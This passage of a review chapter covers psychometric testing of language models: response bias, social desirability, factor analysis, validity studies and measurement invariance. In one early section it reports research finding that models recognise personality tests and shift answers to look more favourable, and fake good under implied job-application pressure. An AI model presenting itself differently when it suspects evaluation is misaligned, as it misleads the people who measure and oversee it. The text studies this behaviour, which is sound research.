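*Socially desirable responding* means giving answers that make a good impression. It depends on each item's content, because a respondent who wants to seem calm has to reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool". On a five-point scale, this respondent might average 1 on the forward items and 5 on the reverse ones. The estimated trait is then 3 + ½(1 − 5) = 1, the lowest possible neuroticism, and the estimated bias is ½(1 + 5) − 3 = 0.

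In the equation, desirability adds a shift s to the trait, so the half-difference estimates θ + s. If s varies between models, that variation counts as trait variance. If s is the same for every model, it moves all trait scores equally and leaves their variance unchanged. Even on a perfectly balanced inventory, where the bias cancels, a high score may still reflect a tendency to give desirable answers rather than the trait itself.

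In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) put between one and 20 items of a 100-item Big Five test into each conversation. When GPT-4 saw 20 items instead of one, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its other four scores rose. The average change was 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality test more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a test changed its scores about as much as showing it five items.

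Salecha and colleagues rewrote the test to check whether this was only acquiescence. Scores moved by 0.76 points when every item was forward-keyed and by 0.37 points in the same direction when every item was reverse-keyed. A change in agreement alone would have moved them in opposite directions. If the rewritten items work equally well, averaging the two shifts cancels the effect of acquiescence and leaves the part due to desirability, about 0.57 points.

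These results may also help explain why the traits in Meyer's study cluster near the midpoint. GPT-4's five scores lay between 2.87 and 3.64 when each conversation contained one item, and Meyer and colleagues ran their main test the same way. This design gives a model few signs that it is being tested, which probably keeps social desirability bias low.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried to remove the shift by changing the response format. Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families each played 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. They answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. In the ordinary format, they rated 60 statements one by one. In the *forced-choice* format, they saw the same statements in 30 pairs and rated which was more accurate.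 The statements in each pair belonged to different traits but were almost equally desirable, such as "I keep my cool" and "I finish what I start" (an invented example).

The pairs work because the answer depends on the difference between the two statements. If a wish to impress makes both equally more attractive, the effect cancels. A general tendency to agree also cancels, but a preference for the left or right side of the scale does not. With ratings, scores shifted significantly towards the desirable end for all 45 combinations of model and trait, compared with only four with pairs.

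The effect size in these comparisons is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts across personas. An average shift of 0.5 gives an effect size of 2.0 if the standard deviation is 0.25, but 0.5 if it is 1. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, who encountered the same statistic, point out that it measures how uniform a reaction is rather than how large. Part of the very large effects with ratings may therefore reflect how consistently a model changes its answers across personas.

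The pairs also recovered the personas' assigned profiles less accurately, though for most models the correlation stayed at or above 0.50. Some of this loss may occur because 30 choices contain less information than 60 ratings. A more basic limit is that the models shifted their answers because they were instructed to, which Okada and colleagues treat as a stress test. The test shows that ratings are easy to distort, but it doesn't measure how much a model distorts them without being asked.

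Implicit pressure is enough to cause some distortion. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola et al., 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.3, on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. It used about 1,000 scenarios per trait and randomised the order of the four possible reactions, so a preference for a label could not produce the results. When the prompt described the test as part of a job application at a psychological treatment centre, most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism, and all seven scored lower on psychopathy. An explicit instruction to appear ruthless for a leadership post raised Machiavellianism and narcissism scores by more than 70 percentage points in most models.

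Socially desirable answers may not always be errors, since developers train models to be kind and calm, and a model that describes itself this way may be describing its training correctly. But self-descriptions shift depending on who seems to be asking, so at most one version can match what the model does elsewhere.

### How far the result extends

The study by Meyer and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of response bias in language models, but 46 of the 56 models it tested are open-weight, with at most 70 billion parameters. Among these, bias declined only weakly with size. The ten proprietary models were less biased, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to estimate the bias share separately, so the 81–90%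 figure can't be assumed to apply to leading models.

Meyer and colleagues reply that the average human is a fairer comparison, because averaging removes the noise in individual answers, and that both groups of models are more biased than this average. But averaging over thousands of people also cancels their real biases, since some lean towards agreement and others away from it. Comparing models with individual people seems more informative, even though noise somewhat inflates those people's apparent bias.

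The choice to treat each model as one respondent in its default state also affects the result. Personas create differences in content, and the models tested by Okada and colleagues reproduced their assigned profiles well when rating ordinary statements under the honest instruction, so their answers evidently depended on what the items said. Bias may dominate when a model has little information about itself to answer from, and weaken when the prompt supplies some. This is only a conjecture, because the models in the two studies also differ in size and generation. The default state is still the relevant one for someone who wants to know the disposition of a deployed assistant.

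Temperature zero is a smaller concern. It exaggerates slight preferences between answers, which could inflate the bias of individual models. But the relation between keying and consistency also held when the researchers used the scores a model assigned to each answer, which show how slight a preference is.

The items may be at fault. "I like to go to parties" assumes a body and a social life, and a model without either can base its answer only on the form of the question. If so, the study shows that human inventories fail on language models, but not whether the models have dispositions that better items would reveal. Meyer and colleagues accept this and warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. They cite Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings, in which models differed in more than a general tendency to rate high or low. But those ratings measure how models judge words, which is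 quite different from measuring caution or neuroticism.

Meyer and colleagues suggest that testers who want to keep an existing inventory could reverse the response scale for half the items, so that 1 means "very accurate" and 5 means "very inaccurate". This would avoid the laborious task of writing good reverse-keyed items, but nobody has tried it. Reversing the scale for all the items wouldn't help, because trait and bias would remain confounded.

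The remedy should work against a preference for high numbers but not against acquiescence, the tendency to agree. Suppose the bias of 1.0 in the earlier example consists of 0.6 from the preference for high numbers and 0.4 from acquiescence. On the normal scale, the forward items average 3.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 4.2. On the reversed scale, after flipping, they average 3.2 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.0. The mean of the two is 3.6. The preference for high numbers cancels out, but the score is still 0.4 too high because of acquiescence. For the open-weight models, a first trial might not need new data. Meyer and colleagues presented items in separate conversations under both the normal and the fully reversed order, so taking half the answers from each set would imitate a half-reversed test.

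## Which dimensions model answers fall into

Separating trait from bias assumes the tester already knows which items measure which trait. For people, psychologists worked this out with *factor analysis*, which infers dimensions from the correlations among answers. Its best-known result is the Big Five. Several groups have tested whether language models' answers fall into the same five dimensions. Most found that they don't, but one prominent study reports valid Big Five scores for some larger models. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the researchers tested and what they counted as success.

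### From correlations to factors

Suppose a few hundred respondents rate four statements, and their ratings correlate like this:

| | I talk a lot | I enjoy company | I plan ahead | I check my work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I talk a lot | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| I enjoy company | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| I plan ahead | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| I check my work | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Factor analysis starts from this *correlation matrix* and looks for a small number of factors that reproduce it. If the items are standardized and the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between an item and a factor, and the correlation between items i and j is

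$$r_{ij} = \sum_f \lambda_{if}\,\lambda_{jf}$$

where f runs over the factors. No single factor can produce both the 0.6 and the 0.2, but two can. Let every statement load 0.63 on the first factor, and let the second have loadings of 0.45 for the two sociable statements and −0.45 for the two diligent ones. Statements within a pair then correlate at 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, and statements from different pairs at 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

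Researchers use the matrix's *eigenvalues* to help choose the number of factors. Each eigenvalue gives the variance along one dimension, in units of one item's variance. Here they are 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A common rule keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, which here means two. This rule keeps too many dimensions on long tests, because 400 respondents answering 60 unrelated items would produce a largest eigenvalue of about 1.9 by chance. *Parallel analysis* keeps only dimensions whose eigenvalues exceed those from random data of the same size.

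The loadings are still not unique. *Rotation* turns the factors to new positions without changing the correlations they reproduce:

| Loadings on factors 1 and 2 | Unrotated | Rotated | Rotated, factors allowed to correlate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sociable statements | 0.63, 0.45 | 0.76, 0.13 | 0.77, 0 |
| The two diligent statements | 0.63, −0.45 | 0.13, 0.76 | 0, 0.77 |

In the last column, the two factors correlate at 0.33. Psychologists usually prefer this kind of solution, called *simple structure*, in which each item loads on only one factor. But all three columns fit the data equally well. The last can be read as two related traits, sociability and diligence, and the first as a general tendency to agree, or to make a good impression, plus a contrast between sociable and diligent respondents.

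Several of these studies use *principal component analysis*, a method similar to factor analysis. It summarizes all the variance in the items, including noise, while factor analysis models only the variance they share.

### Testing a structure fixed in advance

An *exploratory* analysis lets the data determine which items load on which factor. In a *confirmatory* analysis, the researcher specifies the pattern beforehand, usually by setting most loadings to zero, and checks how well it reproduces the correlations. Two common fit indices are

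$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi_0^2 - df_0}, \qquad \text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df\,(n-1)}}$$

Here χ² measures the model's misfit, df is its degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of correlations minus the number of free parameters), and n is the number of respondents. The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which no items correlate. Sixteen items have 120 correlations, so a one-factor model with 16 loadings has 104 degrees of freedom. With 401 respondents, a χ² of 304 exceeds the degrees of freedom by 200. If the baseline model's χ² exceeds its degrees of freedom by 2,000, the CFI is 1 − 200/2,000 = 0.90 and the RMSEA is 0.07. By the usual conventions, a model fits well if its CFI is at least 0.95 and its RMSEA is at most 0.06.

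A *congruence coefficient* compares a factor from one group with a factor from another:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \;\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of item i in the two groups. Suppose an extraversion factor in people has loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 on two forward-keyed items and −0.7 and −0.6 on two reverse-keyed ones, before anyone flips them. A factor in models with loadings of 0.6, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 has a congruence of 0.94 with it, close to the 0.95 at which many researchers treat two factors as the same. A factor with loadings of 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 has a congruence of zero. Models that differ only in how readily they agree would produce that second factor.

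### Why a factor's name is a hypothesis

A factor shows that certain answers rise and fall together across the respondents in the sample. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, point out that a factor does not show which phenomenon causes this pattern or how. Finding no factor does not show that a trait is absent, because a trait that all respondents have to the same degree creates no correlations.

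A factor can explain variance in models' answers without reflecting a meaningful trait. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 instruments, including a questionnaire about "gavagai", a word with no meaning. The first factor of the gavagai questionnaire accounted for 27.9% of the variance in the models' answers, about as much as the first factor of a questionnaire on regulating emotions (28.7%).

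Naming a factor "extraversion" therefore implies predictions that can fail. *Construct validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the trait it is named after, depends on whether those predictions hold. *Content validity* requires items that are relevant to the trait and make sense for the respondent. *Convergent validity* requires the score to correlate with other tests of the same trait, and *discriminant validity* requires weaker correlations with tests of other traits. *Structural validity* requires the items to group as the theory predicts. The three safety factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues extracted have not yet passed most of these checks.

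### Five factors in people, but not in personas

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (posted in 2023, published in 2025), Sühr and colleagues tested structural validity with the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters each answered as 100 personas, such as a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing. The researchers extracted five rotated components for each model. In people, each component has high loadings on the items of one trait, with opposite signs for forward- and reverse-keyed items. None of the three models showed this pattern, whether the researchers presented the items one at a time or all in one conversation. GPT-4 came closest, separating forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items to a limited extent.

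Human answers also miss the usual cutoffs for fit in confirmatory factor analysis, so GPT-4's results need to be compared with them. For the complete five-factor model, GPT-4's comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.58 at best, far below the 0.95 cutoff. The human CFI was only 0.71, though it came from a different Big Five inventory. When Sühr and colleagues fitted a separate single-factor model for each trait, the fit was about as good for GPT-4 (0.78) as for people (0.79).

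They then split each trait into three facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion. The fit rose to 0.90 for human answers but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4's. This contrast probably reflects a difference in method. A factor model whose three facets can correlate includes the single-factor model as a special case, so it should hardly ever fit worse. The published fit values for the language models imply 54 degrees of freedom per trait, which is the number for three uncorrelated facets of four items each. Correlated facets would leave 51. If the analysis required the facets to be uncorrelated, the drop in fit shows only that facets of one trait correlate in GPT-4's answers, as they do in people's.

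The study's main evidence is still the missing five-component pattern, which doesn't depend on this comparison. Sühr and colleagues also show that reliability coefficients would not have revealed the problem. Llama 2 had an average alpha of 0.94 when given the items together, but its average RMSEA for a single factor was 0.65, more than ten times the usual limit.

### Repeated runs of one model

Peereboom and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4, without personas, to complete the 60-item HEXACO inventory and a 42-item test of dark traits about 400 times each. They ran the models at randomly chosen temperatures between 0 and 1 and counted each run as one respondent. They then compared the results with those of 365 people in the United Kingdom.

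GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. On the HEXACO, the confirmatory model fitted the human answers moderately well (CFI 0.75, RMSEA 0.07). For GPT-3.5 it produced impossible correlations above 1, and for the older GPT-4 it did not converge. An exploratory analysis of the human answers largely recovered the expected dimensions. For both GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. Response bias would produce such a factor, because a run that tends towards high numbers gets low scores on all the reverse-keyed items once their scoring is flipped.

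The dark-trait answers failed a preliminary check of whether the items share enough variance for factor analysis. Peereboom and colleagues take this to mean that no latent factor lies behind the answers. But another of their checks found that some items were almost perfectly predictable from the others, so the answers may have been too redundant to analyse rather than unrelated.

Their comparison of scale scores shows the risk of a common shortcut, which is to treat human-like correlations as evidence of construct validity. In people, honesty-humility correlated between −0.33 and −0.57 with the four dark traits. The older GPT-4 had weaker correlations in the same direction (−0.22 to −0.24), which a tester could easily have accepted as such evidence. GPT-3.5 had correlations of about +0.41, meaning that runs scoring higher on honesty-humility also tended to score higher on the dark traits,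 including sadism.

Differences between runs of one model come from random sampling, so this design can't detect a trait that the model has at a constant level. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not work if a model is more like an individual than a population. They argue that honesty-humility and the dark traits should correlate negatively even then, but correlations between people need not hold within one person. The study is good evidence that variation between runs has no human-like structure, but it provides little evidence about how models differ from each other.

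### Differences between 244 models

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, collected a sample large enough to study those differences. They first assessed the content validity of five candidate Big Five inventories and found it adequate for items adapted for language models but not for the original human items. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

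Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. If this figure refers to single answers, comparisons between models could still be useful. Even if the remaining 97% were all independent error, averaging over 60 items would give a reliability of 0.03/(0.03 + 0.97/60), or 0.65. Any part of the 97% that comes from differences between items would cancel out, raising the reliability further.

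The correlations between traits are a more serious problem for the Big Five. Four of the five dimensions correlated at 0.92 or higher and merged into one. Two scores that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance, so reporting them as separate traits is mostly redundant. Better items did not restore the human structure, which weakens the argument that earlier tests failed only because their statements were written for respondents with a body and a social life.

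Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning moved scores towards socially desirable traits, which could help explain the merger. Suppose half the models in a sample are base models and half are tuned, two traits are uncorrelated within each half with a standard deviation of 0.1, and tuning raises both by 0.5. Across the whole sample, the traits would correlate at 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.01) = 0.86. The resulting factor would reflect how developers had trained the models, and an analysis of only the tuned models might find a different structure. Reporting the correlations separately for each group would show how much of the merger tuning explains.

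### Evidence that some scores are valid

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They gave 18 models, up to GPT-4o, two Big Five inventories, one with 300 items and one with 44. To create variation, they combined 50 short biographies, which mention details such as favourite foods and jobs, with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the scale, giving 1,250 profiles per model.

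The test of convergent validity correlated each trait on the long inventory with the same trait on the short one, and required these correlations to average at least 0.60. Discriminant validity required them to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Base models failed both tests.

| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
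| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The 0.90 correlation is impressive because the two inventories come from different research traditions. It shows that GPT-4o, given a biography, describes the same character in both tests. The correlations between different traits were less reassuring, averaging about 0.4 in absolute value even for the best models, whereas the Big Five are only weakly correlated in people.

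Serapio-García and colleagues left factor analysis out of their validity criteria for three reasons. They were not building a new test, they considered factor analysis unnecessary for averaged scores that pass the other checks, and they thought that repeating the same 50 biographies with different instructions doesn't create enough random individual variation. But the convergent and discriminant correlations use the same 1,250 profiles. If the profiles are not independent enough for factor analysis, the precision of those correlations is also in doubt, and the effective sample may be closer to 50 than to 1,250.

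They ran an exploratory analysis "with great caution", extracting five factors from each suitable model and choosing the rotation easiest to interpret. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, just over 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor. For Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, less than 45% did. GPT-4o's factor scores correlated with the ordinary trait scores at 0.71 on average, but at only 0.41 for extraversion, which means that the "extraversion" factor and the extraversion score shared 17% of their variance.

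The base model PaLM 62B again shows that a strong factor need not be a trait. Its McDonald's omega, which measures how far one factor accounts for the items, was 1.00 on all five scales, but its alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Serapio-García and colleagues interpret this to mean that the factors were distinct but the answers were inconsistent. A simpler explanation is that the single factor in each scale was response bias, which lowers alpha when a scale mixes forward- and reverse-keyed items.

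### How much of the disagreement comes from design

| Study | Respondents | Source of variation | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues | 100 personas per model | Biographies | Do items form five groups? | No |
| Peereboom and colleagues | About 400 runs per model | Random sampling | Do items form the expected groups? | No |
| Zierahn and colleagues | 244 models | Differences between models | Are the five traits distinct? | Four merge |
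| Serapio-García and colleagues | 1,250 profiles per model | Biographies and wordings | Do two inventories agree? | Yes, for some larger tuned models |

The two persona studies are the most directly comparable, because Sühr and colleagues took their biographies from Serapio-García's project. Both tested a version of GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and their results for these models disagree less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-3.5 failed the discriminant criterion in Serapio-García and colleagues' study and showed no five-factor structure in Sühr and colleagues' study. Llama 2 passed the criterion only narrowly, if at all, since Serapio-García and colleagues give its difference as 0.42 in one place and 0.39 in another. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o passed most clearly, but Sühr and colleagues did not test them. In both studies, more capable models had a more human-like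 structure.

The length of the inventories probably matters too. The long inventory in Serapio-García's study has 60 items per trait, while the one Sühr and colleagues used has 12. If a trait accounts for only 9% of the variance in each item (a loading of 0.3) and the rest is independent noise, the average of 60 items has a reliability of 0.86, so two tests of that length would agree well. The average of 12 items has a reliability of only 0.54. Long scales can therefore produce strong convergent correlations even when the individual items are poor indicators, and item-level factor analysis is more likely to reveal the weakness. Sühr and colleagues suggest test length as one explanation, and better simulation of human personalities by PaLM as another.

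Exposure to the tests during training could make the persona results look more human. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined whether models had memorized inventories, could score them and could aim for a particular score. Most showed contamination with widely used inventories, including the 44-item one from Serapio-García's study. A model that has learned which statements measure extraversion can rate them consistently for any character. Peereboom's dark-trait test appeared after the training cutoffs of GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4, and neither model produced a usable structure on it. This only weakly supports the contamination explanation, because the same models also failed on the much older HEXACO.

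These differences resolve most of the conflict. Some large, tuned models can portray a character with human-like consistency, at least at the level of whole scales. But no study in the table found the five human dimensions when comparing models at their default settings or runs of one model. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) presents Serapio-García's framework as the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots. The validation covers the characters the chatbots played, so it doesn't support claims about the personality of an assistant without a persona.

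### One dominant dimension across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues looked for the dimensions that separate models by starting from the models' answers instead of the Big Five. They gave 50 models, including GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 45 questionnaires on topics including personality, emotions, values and well-being. They sent each item in a separate request and assigned no persona. They summarized each questionnaire by its first factor or component, then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 summary scores.

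The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. With 45 unrelated scores and 50 respondents, chance would produce a first component of about 8%, so chance does not explain the first component found here. Scores on it ranged from −10.34 for GPT-5.4 Pro to 8.05 for Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. Models from the same developer could be far apart, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at −7.54.

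The 47.1% is a share of the variance in the summary scores, not in the answers themselves. A questionnaire's first dimension typically covered about 30% of the variance in its items, which suggests that the shared component accounts for very roughly 14% of the variance in answers. Keeping only each questionnaire's strongest dimension also favours any tendency that affects all the questionnaires, because it discards narrower traits that came second.

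Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the "Pinocchio dimension" and interpret it partly as a model's willingness to claim inner experience. In the first of three analyses offered as evidence, they used the meanings of the words in 1,324 items to predict how strongly each item correlated with the component. Items with words for bodily symptoms and distress, such as "dizziness" and "grief", tended to have higher correlations. But word meanings explained only 6.9% of the variation between items, and distress is also undesirable, so this analysis can't separate willingness to claim inner experience from willingness to endorse undesirable items.

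For a second kind of evidence, Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human. Disagreement between models, measured as the variance on a typical item, fell by 61%. If models differ because some deny having experiences, this instruction should reduce disagreement most on items about experience. The 20 items with the largest reductions do include ones about imagery, inner speech and empathy, but also ones about persistence and the item "How I dress is important to me". The researchers then scored each model, weighting items by how much disagreement fell, and the scores correlated at 0.864 with the component.

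That 0.864 correlation is weaker support than it seems, because the score uses the same answers as the component and adds up unflipped ratings with only positive weights. A model that rated nearly everything highly would get a high score whatever the items described, so response bias could also produce the correlation.

Seven of the ten items most negatively correlated with the component come from the BIS/BAS scales, a test of sensitivity to reward and punishment. In the standard version, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If Plisiecki and colleagues kept that order, models with high scores on the component agreed with these statements too, which suggests a readiness to agree more than a preference for high numbers. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, since the same models tended to reject "I usually remain calm without getting frustrated". Scales on which low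 numbers mean agreement would also give some items the wrong sign in the analyses of item content, which treat a positive correlation as agreement.

For the third kind of evidence, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, and the analysis used 289 of the items. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component (r = 0.225), and socially desirable items tended to correlate negatively (r = −0.385). Both relationships remained when the analysis included all six properties together, while the other four properties no longer had a clear effect. Models at the high end of the component thus agreed more with statements about feelings and with unflattering statements.

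Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variation in how items relate to the component, not 22.1% of the component itself or of the differences between models. Alone, inner-life content explained about 5% of the variation between items and social desirability about 15%, so a name based on desirability would have at least as much support as "Pinocchio". Some of the unexplained variation is noise. Even a complete explanation would concern what models say about themselves, and Plisiecki and colleagues stress that it would not show whether models have experiences.

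Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the dimension comes from training that makes models agreeable and discourages them from presenting themselves as human. Zierahn's comparison of base and tuned models supports the first part of this explanation. Models from the same developer differ widely, which makes a deliberate policy less likely. Plisiecki and colleagues propose testing open models at successive stages of training.

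A dominant component, explaining 41.3% of the variance, also appeared when models were asked to answer as themselves, using whatever in their processing came closest to the human experience. But the models' rankings on the weighted score correlated at only 0.48 between the two prompts, so the evidence for a strong shared dimension is stronger than the evidence for any model's position on it.

Questionnaires designed for humans can reveal only the dimensions their items cover. Contreras used items that describe chatbots' habits and extracted five factors, named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. These names are hypotheses about what the factors represent.

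## Measurement invariance across model sizes and versions

Contreras found those five factors by analysing all 25 models together. An item that indicates deference in one group of models could still indicate something else in another, and comparing the two groups' scores would then be misleading. *Measurement invariance* is the condition that items relate to the trait in the same way in every group that a tester compares. In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues use a formal definition by the psychometrician William Meredith:

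$$F(X \mid \theta, g) = F(X \mid \theta)$$

F is the probability distribution of the answers X, and g is the group. Once θ is known, knowing the group does not improve predictions of the answers. A small model and a large model that are equally cautious must therefore have the same chance of refusing each request, though large models may still be more cautious on average.

### Three levels of invariance

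Psychometricians usually test for invariance in steps. They take the linear model for a rating item and let its intercept α and loading λ differ between groups:

$$X_{ig} = \alpha_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\theta + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

| Level | What the groups share | What a tester can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factor | Only whether the groups have the same dimensions |
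| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels |

*Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of household water and energy use, follows this order. It fits a model with free loadings and intercepts, then one with equal loadings, then one with equal loadings and intercepts, and checks how much the fit changes at each step.

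Suppose a caution item has an intercept of 3.0 in small models and 3.4 in large ones, with a loading of 0.6 in both. The item meets the metric condition but not the scalar one. A training method that raises θ by 1 raises the rating by 0.6 in both groups, so a tester can compare its effects across sizes. But a small and a large model that both have a θ of 0 score 3.0 and 3.4, and a tester who compared average ratings would mistake the 0.4 gap for a difference in caution. If the loading in large models were 0.3, the tester could not compare effects either, because the same training method would seem half as effective in large models.

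### Differential item functioning

The counterpart in item response theory is *differential item functioning*, or DIF. An item has DIF if respondents with the same θ but from different groups have different probabilities of passing it. The two approaches correspond closely, because the expression inside the two-parameter model can be written as a line:

$$a(\theta - b) = a\theta - ab$$

The discrimination a plays the part of the loading, and −ab that of the intercept.

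Suppose a harmful request has discrimination a = 1.5 for both small and large models, but its difficulty is 0 for small models and 1 for large ones. At trait level θ = 0, small models refuse it 50% of the time and large ones 18%. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) calls this uniform differential item functioning (DIF), because the shift in difficulty is the same at every trait level. DIF is non-uniform when the discriminations differ. If the difficulty is 0 in both groups but a is 1.5 for small models and 0.5 for large ones, large models refuse less often at θ = 1 (62% against 82%) and more often at θ = −1 (38% against 18%).

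A gap between two groups' raw refusal rates is not DIF, since one group may be more cautious. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* compared models' answers to each item in Chinese and English. It cautions that the shifts it reports are not DIF in the usual sense because it did not adjust them for the trait.

That adjustment requires groups whose trait levels overlap. The *Q&A Test* study split students at the median of estimated ability and looked for DIF between the upper and lower halves. One item had a shift of 76.61 log-odds, although 4.6 is enough to move a probability from 50% to 99%. The two halves had almost no ability levels in common, so the regression could barely separate the effect of group from the effect of ability. Comparing model sizes would raise the same problem if every large model were more cautious than every small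 one.

### Between people and models

Comparisons of people with models at their default settings fail at the first level, configural invariance, because the models' answers do not fall into the five dimensions found in people. In their earlier study of personality tests, Sühr and colleagues could not test the later levels, which require a satisfactory fit within each group. They left comparisons between groups of models, such as Llama and GPT, to future work.

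Models that play real people come closer to reproducing the human grouping of items. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's Big Five answers with those of models given information about the same people. Gemma-4-31B reproduced the human grouping with several kinds of information. Qwen 3.5 Plus often did so only after the researchers removed items, many of them reverse-keyed, and in one condition it failed to do so. Like the favourable results for personas in earlier studies, this is evidence about how well models play characters.

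*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls invariance tests "trivial and irrelevant" as a measure of how well models simulate personality, since even human populations from different cultures fail them. This is a reasonable objection to grading simulations by invariance, but average scores are still hard to compare without it. A difference between two cultures' average scores is also hard to interpret if they fail the test for equal intercepts.

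### A trend made by the questionnaire

Comparisons among models avoid the question of whether a model can have a human trait, but they still require invariance. The trait-plus-bias model shows how a scale can produce a trend that the models don't have. Suppose three sizes of a model all have a true trait level of 3.2 on a five-point scale, and their bias towards high numbers shrinks with size:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
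|---|---|---|---|
| True trait | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Response bias | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Score, all items forward-keyed | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Score, balanced keying | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Score, all items reverse-keyed, after flipping | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

If the trait is neuroticism, a researcher using only forward-keyed items would conclude that models become calmer as they grow, while one using only reverse-keyed items would reach the opposite conclusion. The loadings are the same at every size, but the intercept of a forward-keyed item falls by 0.8 as models grow, so the scale has metric but not scalar invariance.

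The example requires the models to be biased in the same direction. In the data of Meyer and colleagues, some models are biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Suppose half the small models have a bias of +1.0 and half −1.0, while the large ones are split evenly between +0.2 and −0.2. On an all-forward scale the average is 3.2 at both sizes, but the small models score 4.2 or 2.2 and the large ones 3.4 or 3.0. This would falsely suggest that models converge on a shared character as they grow. A researcher who followed a single family of models could still get the false trend in the table.

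### What changes with size

Meyer and colleagues measured the magnitude of the bias, regardless of direction, in 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its correlations with the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none was statistically significant. With 46 models, however, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.50 to 0.04, so the data are compatible with either a moderate decline or none. The difference between open-weight and proprietary models is larger. On the instruments with both kinds of keying, the average bias was 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. A chart running from small open models to leading proprietary ones could therefore easily show a false trend.

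The noise in the answers also changes with model size. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave models a 44-item Big Five inventory and a 27-item test of dark traits in 250 random orders. The main comparison ran at temperature zero and kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation, so different answers to the same question came from the order of the items. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 points per question.

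The standard deviation of 0.3 applies to single questions. If the shifts were independent, a trait score averaged over nine questions would have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from reordered questionnaires.

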